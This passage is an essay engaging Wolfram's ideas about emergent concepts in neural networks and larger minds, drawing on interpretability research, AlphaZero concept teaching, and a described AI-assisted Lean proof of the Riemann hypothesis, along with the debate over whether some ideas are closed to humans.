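When a network processes real inputs, similar inputs tend to produce clusters of similar activity, which Wolfram calls emergent concepts. He thinks today's networks can easily have millions of them, mostly without words in any human language. He leaves open whether these concepts are useful on their own or are "incidental examples of compression" that only serve the next layer of the same network.

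Single neurons are a poor place to look for them, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers try to recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to write each pattern of activity x as a sum:

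x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here each d is the direction of one feature, the matching z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalizes errors in the sum and, in the standard version, large values of z. This pushes most z's to zero, so a few features out of a very large pool account for each pattern.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages.

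This seems to support Wolfram's "millions", but the researchers chose the number of features in advance. In the largest autoencoder, 65 percent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. The test used to check features also favors concepts that have names, because a feature that nobody can describe can't pass it. Templeton and colleagues proposed a description for a feature and had another model score how well the text that activated the feature fit that description.

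It is also unclear how many of the features belong to the network and how many are products of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best type recovered 43 percent. All four still reproduced the activity fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of its variance. They mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is a problem when looking for concepts so unusual that humans haven't named them.

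Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are real. The result doesn't prove that the features of a normal autoencoder are meaningless, because a partly random one can still learn a lot with its other parts.

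Autoencoder features can also be hard to reproduce. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30 percent of their features in one large test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that even simple methods steered language models better than autoencoders did. Networks may still have millions of emergent concepts, but a plausible label isn't enough to identify one. A better test is whether someone else can learn the concept and use it.

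### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that humans didn't already have. The program became stronger than any human by playing against itself, and it never saw a human game. Even so, researchers can read many human chess concepts from its activity, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022).

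AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared its preferred line of play with lines it had rated lower. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity for which, at every step t,

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity along a worse one. Such a direction stands for something that the preferred line increases. With the inequality reversed, it stands for something the line avoids. The researchers kept v simple by favoring directions with few nonzero entries, and they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

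They then filtered the candidates. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions that involved it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did when trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Next they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Less than 2 percent of the candidates survived. The others weren't necessarily useless, since many may have been concepts that humans already knew or that the earlier version had already learned.

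Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
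| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to attack it, and only then retreated to e3. That pawn move weakens Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so only the combination was new. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what unites the puzzles for this concept, but the grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on them.

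The evidence that the players learned specific concepts is weak. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses, the usual standard error can't be below about 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported. The researchers also had no comparison group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, although they made that comparison for the networks. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may instead have started looking for stranger moves.

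Even so, this is fairly direct evidence on Wolfram's open question, and it suggests that at least some emergent concepts are useful outside the network that formed them. It also weakens the link he draws between concepts and words, because the grandmasters seem to have learned the concepts from examples alone.

### New words for a network's concepts

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried coining words instead. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then adjusted the numbers that represent the word until prompts containing it produced the intended kind of answer, such as flattery or a single sentence. Across seven concepts, the new word closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training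 examples.

Gemma could often explain its new word, although it had never seen a definition. Replacing the word with a description based on these explanations closed 83 percent of the gap. Some of the synonyms Gemma gave made little sense to people but still worked. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

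People already had most of these concepts, so the experiment mainly shows that they can give a model a word for something they understand. One less familiar concept was answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, and 28 percent of the time when it had only examples in its prompt.

### Whether networks come to share our concepts

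Communication should be easier between minds that already have similar concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks become more alike as they grow. In their tests, larger and better models overlapped more in which things they represented as similar, even when one had learned from images and the other from text. But the overlap between image and text models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

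Larger networks could also become more like each other without becoming more like us. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with people on tasks such as choosing the odd one out of three pictures. They found that a network's size made almost no difference to how well it matched human choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. This fits Wolfram's view that minds with similar experience should be able to translate between their concepts, and that translation gets harder if they sense different parts of reality. How well we can understand a larger mind may therefore depend more on what it learned from than on its size.

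Research on chess gives some evidence that a network's representations can diverge from human concepts in its deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but those layers may instead have already turned familiar concepts into a choice of move.

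### Talking to a larger mind

Wolfram expects that a larger mind could give us a rough, "explain-like-I'm-5" version of its thoughts. But we would be unable to grasp many of its abstractions, like a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

The comparison to a dog seems too pessimistic, because people can ask what a word means and build new meanings out of words they know, and a dog can't. The grandmasters went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half, so they probably learned more than stray fragments. But they are among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn. An average player faced with the discarded concepts might be closer to the dog's position. Wolfram expects the parts of a larger mind that we recognize to be mostly those that resemble our own.

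A simplified explanation can sound right but be wrong. People can sometimes check one without understanding everything behind it. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, replaced a word with its description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. New chess puzzles can provide a similar check. Such checks are harder in philosophy, where there is often no agreed way to tell whether an answer is correct.

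Following an explanation is also easier than coming up with the idea. After seeing one of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". People might understand many of a larger mind's results without being able to find the next one themselves.

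## Higher abstraction, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Wolfram expects a bigger brain to reach higher levels of abstraction as well as hold more concepts. Abstraction means treating many different things as one kind so that we can say something about all of them at once, as we do when we group lions and tigers as "big cats". Wolfram pictures concepts as forming towers of abstraction, in which each concept builds on earlier ones.

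Mathematics has the most layers of abstraction. People came to treat numbers as independent of whatever they counted. With algebra, they could work on a formula without knowing which number x stood for. In the 19th century, mathematicians began to study formal systems whose symbols needn't stand for anything. Higher layers include functions, spaces of functions and category theory, which studies how functions of all kinds combine. Abstraction developed slowly at first. Wolfram notes that for a long time people measured the weight of figs or of wool without a general notion of weight.

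### NestList and functions of functions

Wolfram's main example is NestList, a command in the Wolfram Language that applies a function f to a starting value x over and over. For three steps it gives:

x, f(x), f(f(x)), f(f(f(x)))

If f doubles a number and x is 1, the result is 1, 2, 4, 8. If f is one step of Rule 30 and x is a row with a single black cell, the result is the first four rows of the pattern.

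NestList is a higher-order function, meaning it operates on functions instead of data. Wolfram compares data to nouns and functions to verbs, and says we might call NestList a "metaverb", something ordinary language rarely has. Above it are functions that operate on higher-order functions, and so on.

These levels soon become hard to follow. Let "twice" be the function that turns f into "do f two times". Then twice(twice)(f) does f four times, twice(twice)(twice)(f) does it 16 times, and one more "twice" makes it 65,536 times. Hardly anyone can see this without working it out on paper.

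Wolfram believes that every useful abstraction reflects a pocket of reducibility, because it lets us "jump ahead" without going through all the steps. NestList doesn't really fit this. It can describe a million steps of Rule 30 in a few symbols, but it saves none of the work of running them. His account of category theory, where any sequence of functions counts as a single function, has the same problem. He says this seems to amount to assuming that everything is reducible, but a million steps of Rule 30 also make up a single function, and nobody has a shortcut for computing it.

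NestList does let us state facts that hold for every f, such as that five steps followed by three are the same as eight. So an abstraction can reduce the thinking we have to do without reducing the computation, and a mind that uses higher abstractions won't necessarily get better at predicting irreducible processes.

### One level at a time

Wolfram has watched people, himself included, learn his language, and he concludes that they can usually go up only one level of abstraction at a time. They spend months or years getting used to specific cases, then often grasp the general construct quite quickly. That level has to "settle" before they can start on the next.

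Wolfram suspects that the level of abstraction a person reaches depends partly on education and partly on the brain's capacity. A teacher can show someone where a pocket of reducibility is, but finding a way through a whole network of them may take more "computational ability".

Wolfram has evidence for the role of education but nothing comparable for the role of brain capacity. Some ideas in functional programming, a style that makes heavy use of higher-order functions, seemed hard to understand when he started and are fairly familiar four decades later. Human brains didn't grow in that time. It's easy to mistake an unfamiliar idea for one that needs a bigger brain.

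His candidate for an abstraction that no brain-like system could master is combinators. These are functions that act only on one another, with no numbers or other data underneath. Moses Schönfinkel introduced them in 1920, and two of them are enough to express any computation:

K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K keeps the first of two things and drops the second. S takes x, y and z, gives z to both x and y, then applies the first result to the second. For example, S K K x becomes K x (K x), which is x, so SKK returns its input unchanged. If we represent the number n as "apply a function n times", addition is S(KS)(S(K(S(KS)K))).

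Wolfram calls combinators "almost impenetrably difficult for most humans" because they aren't anchored to anything we have a sense of. But the two rules are easy to follow, and people who work with combinators name the useful combinations and then think in terms of those names, as they do with any other abstraction. Nobody can tell in general what an arbitrary combinator expression will do, but Turing's work implies that no computer can either. So his suspicion seems right only for a task that no computing system can do.

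### What a larger mind could reach

Wolfram thinks a mind with more capacity could use higher-order constructs more routinely and reach more levels of abstraction. There are infinitely many systems of abstractions to build, and ours reflect the accidents of human history, so a larger mind might build quite different ones. But he also says most higher abstractions don't feel "structurally different" once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning still work. That counts somewhat against the idea that the upper levels would be alien to us.

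He also expects larger minds to make what he calls "grand analogies", such as applying an idea from relativity to biological evolution. These require knowledge of many fields, and no human can now keep up with even the basics of all of them. He thinks bigger brains or AIs could do something fundamentally "beyond us" here. His example of such connections is mathematical theorems that link seemingly unrelated areas.

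Wolfram still expects such minds to find our core laws of physics, partly because their computing power would be limited too. This is fairly plausible, since a liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, or 250 million for every neuron in a brain with 100 trillion neurons. Such a brain would need temperature and pressure just as we do. He allows that it might find additional laws, since each new pocket of reducibility is in effect a law about some feature of the world.

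### What the Riemann hypothesis states

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is a good test of these ideas because many people had expected it to require a deep new insight.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis states that, apart from well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only on the vertical line of points with real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

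For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. Each zero adds a wave to this error, and the wave grows roughly as x to the power of the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the error can't grow much faster than √x. At x = 10²⁰, a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave a hundred times higher than if its real part were 1/2.

### How Claude and Alpöge found the proof

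Claude had already tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but in August 2026 Anthropic reported that an attempt had produced a partial result as an "unintended byproduct". Mathematicians had known that slightly more than 5/12 of the zeros lie on the critical line, and the new argument raised this to slightly more than 2/3. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, later gave a new proof based on older papers and asked whether people could have combined the methods in those papers 26 years before Claude. If so, they had lacked a connection between known ideas, though such a connection is much easier to see afterwards.

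The full proof also started from a known idea. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That simpler problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated m times, there can be at most d/m solutions.

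Anything like a repeated zero is hard to find among the whole numbers, because finding it would require something like differentiating them. The new proof imitates repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link acts as one more repetition. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. This was to make the chain about √x links long for a sum over primes up to x.

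*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory show that certain sums over primes never rise more than about √x above their expected value, at any point in a series of long ranges of x.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums over this limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
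3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1.

### Checking a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge published only a four-page note and the proof itself, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

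Others confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent programs then accepted the proof, including two that mathematicians have proved can't accept a false one, given the usual axioms of set theory. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

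On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft in which Alessandro Maria Masullo claimed a proof developed without AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to trust the AI proof over Masullo's, even though they could read only his.

### How long the proof really is

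Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a "joke" and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

Even that is a poor measure of how complicated the idea is. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a project that mapped the code and found that the final argument needed only 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Deleting unused code could remove only about 8 percent. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite that was more than 200 times shorter.

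A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to finish the original and less than a month to finish the short version, and longer to understand either.

### Attempts to extract the ideas

Several people have tried to turn the proof into something humans can follow. Rubinstein wrote a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on that guide and on Sernau's rewrite. She derives the hypothesis from an average of a sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on.

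| Version | Date | Length | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | Short | The key bound from number theory |

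The two human-style accounts both explain why a bound on sums over primes implies the hypothesis, but neither fully proves the bound. By early December, people had extracted the easier part of the argument, but the only complete proof of the harder part was in Lean. Two weeks is very little time, though, and interest is high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

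### New abstractions or a long run of steps

People seem able to extract at least one idea from the proof, that a long chain of theta lifts can stand in for a repeated zero. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to its "new ideas". But nobody has yet pointed to a new level of abstraction in it. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

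Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compared the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three human proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. All five were written in Lean, and Zador automatically sorted their steps into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five.

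This fits Wolfram's prediction about grand analogies better than his prediction about higher levels. But the evidence is rough. Zador's program sorted whole files by their names and the names of the results in them. The original proof also had to build many background theories that weren't yet in Mathlib, which probably makes it look broader than a proof that could take them from the library. Sorting the steps of Sernau's compact edition would be a fairer test.

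Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a human could. This comparison leaves out Alpöge's account of how they used an analogy with Stepanov's argument to decide where to search. Zador also recounts that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao expected the solution to such a problem to require either an entirely new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. So far the proof looks more like such a link.

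Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the AI proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in a 2016 match of the board game Go. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, but they came to understand it, and professionals went on to learn from AI play. If the comparison holds, mathematicians will likewise come to understand the proof and learn from it.

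### Who asks the questions

Two months before the proof, Wolfram (2026) argued in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* that people could not leave mathematical research to AI. He accepts that AI is good at making connections, since it has effectively read millions of papers, while a human has typically read hundreds. But he thinks great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, and that human imagination guides the choice of questions. He recalls similar talk of mathematics becoming pointless when he released Mathematica in 1988, but he thinks the software only raised the level of what people could do.

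This is hard to reconcile with his 2025 essay, where larger minds have infinitely many possible directions and might pursue goals far from any "indigenous human goals". A mind like that would surely ask its own questions. The two essays are compatible if the later one is about what humans will count as great mathematics, but then its claim is about human interests and doesn't identify anything AI can't do.

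The Riemann hypothesis partly supports him, because a human asked the question in 1859 and people cared about the answer for that reason. The August result fits his view less well, because nobody had asked Claude to improve the proven share of zeros, and mathematicians still found the improvement worth studying.

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

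The proof that followed in November closely matched what they described, since it settled the question before anyone could explain the answer. But Sernau and Rubinstein both used AI to make the argument shorter or clearer, so AI can evidently help with understanding too, if someone asks it to.

### Whether some ideas are closed to us

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument starts from the universality of computation. Any thinking another mind does is a computation, which a human with enough time and external memory could also carry out. A larger mind might therefore be faster or hold more at once, but tools can make up these differences. He thinks that claiming we could never grasp some explanations, even with such help, amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

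Deutsch's argument is weakest in the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A computer checked every line of the Riemann proof without understanding any of it, and a person who did the same by hand might not understand it either. The argument also requires that people can always find an explanation they can grasp, which universality alone doesn't establish.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. Just as some things we understand are closed to monkeys, he argues, others may be closed to us. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We observe consciousness through introspection and the brain through our senses, but neither shows us both. He concludes that we can't form a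 concept of the link between them, although the link is perfectly natural.

Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, whereas we understand the questions McGinn says we can't answer. This weakens the analogy, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand its answer. McGinn's argument also depends on the claim that we could never infer the missing concept from what we observe, which is hard to show for any concept we don't have. The Riemann proof provides little evidence about this, because it seems to use concepts mathematicians already had.

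Wolfram's view is between the two, somewhat closer to Deutsch's. He thinks the universality of computation makes it plausible that we can meaningfully discuss minds beyond ours. He also thinks that fully appreciating what they do will take progress in "our whole human intellectual edifice", which suggests a delay more than a permanent barrier. Unlike Deutsch, he thinks the size of a brain may limit how far it can go through a network of abstractions, even with education.

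Wolfram and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. If a process is computationally irreducible, a larger mind has no short explanation of it either, so Deutsch can say that we aren't missing one. The hard case for him is an explanation that a larger mind could hold all at once but that we couldn't break into parts small enough for us. Working memory holds only a few items, but one item can be an abstraction that stands for a great deal, which is how people follow long proofs. Wolfram doesn't give an example of an idea that can't be divided into such parts.
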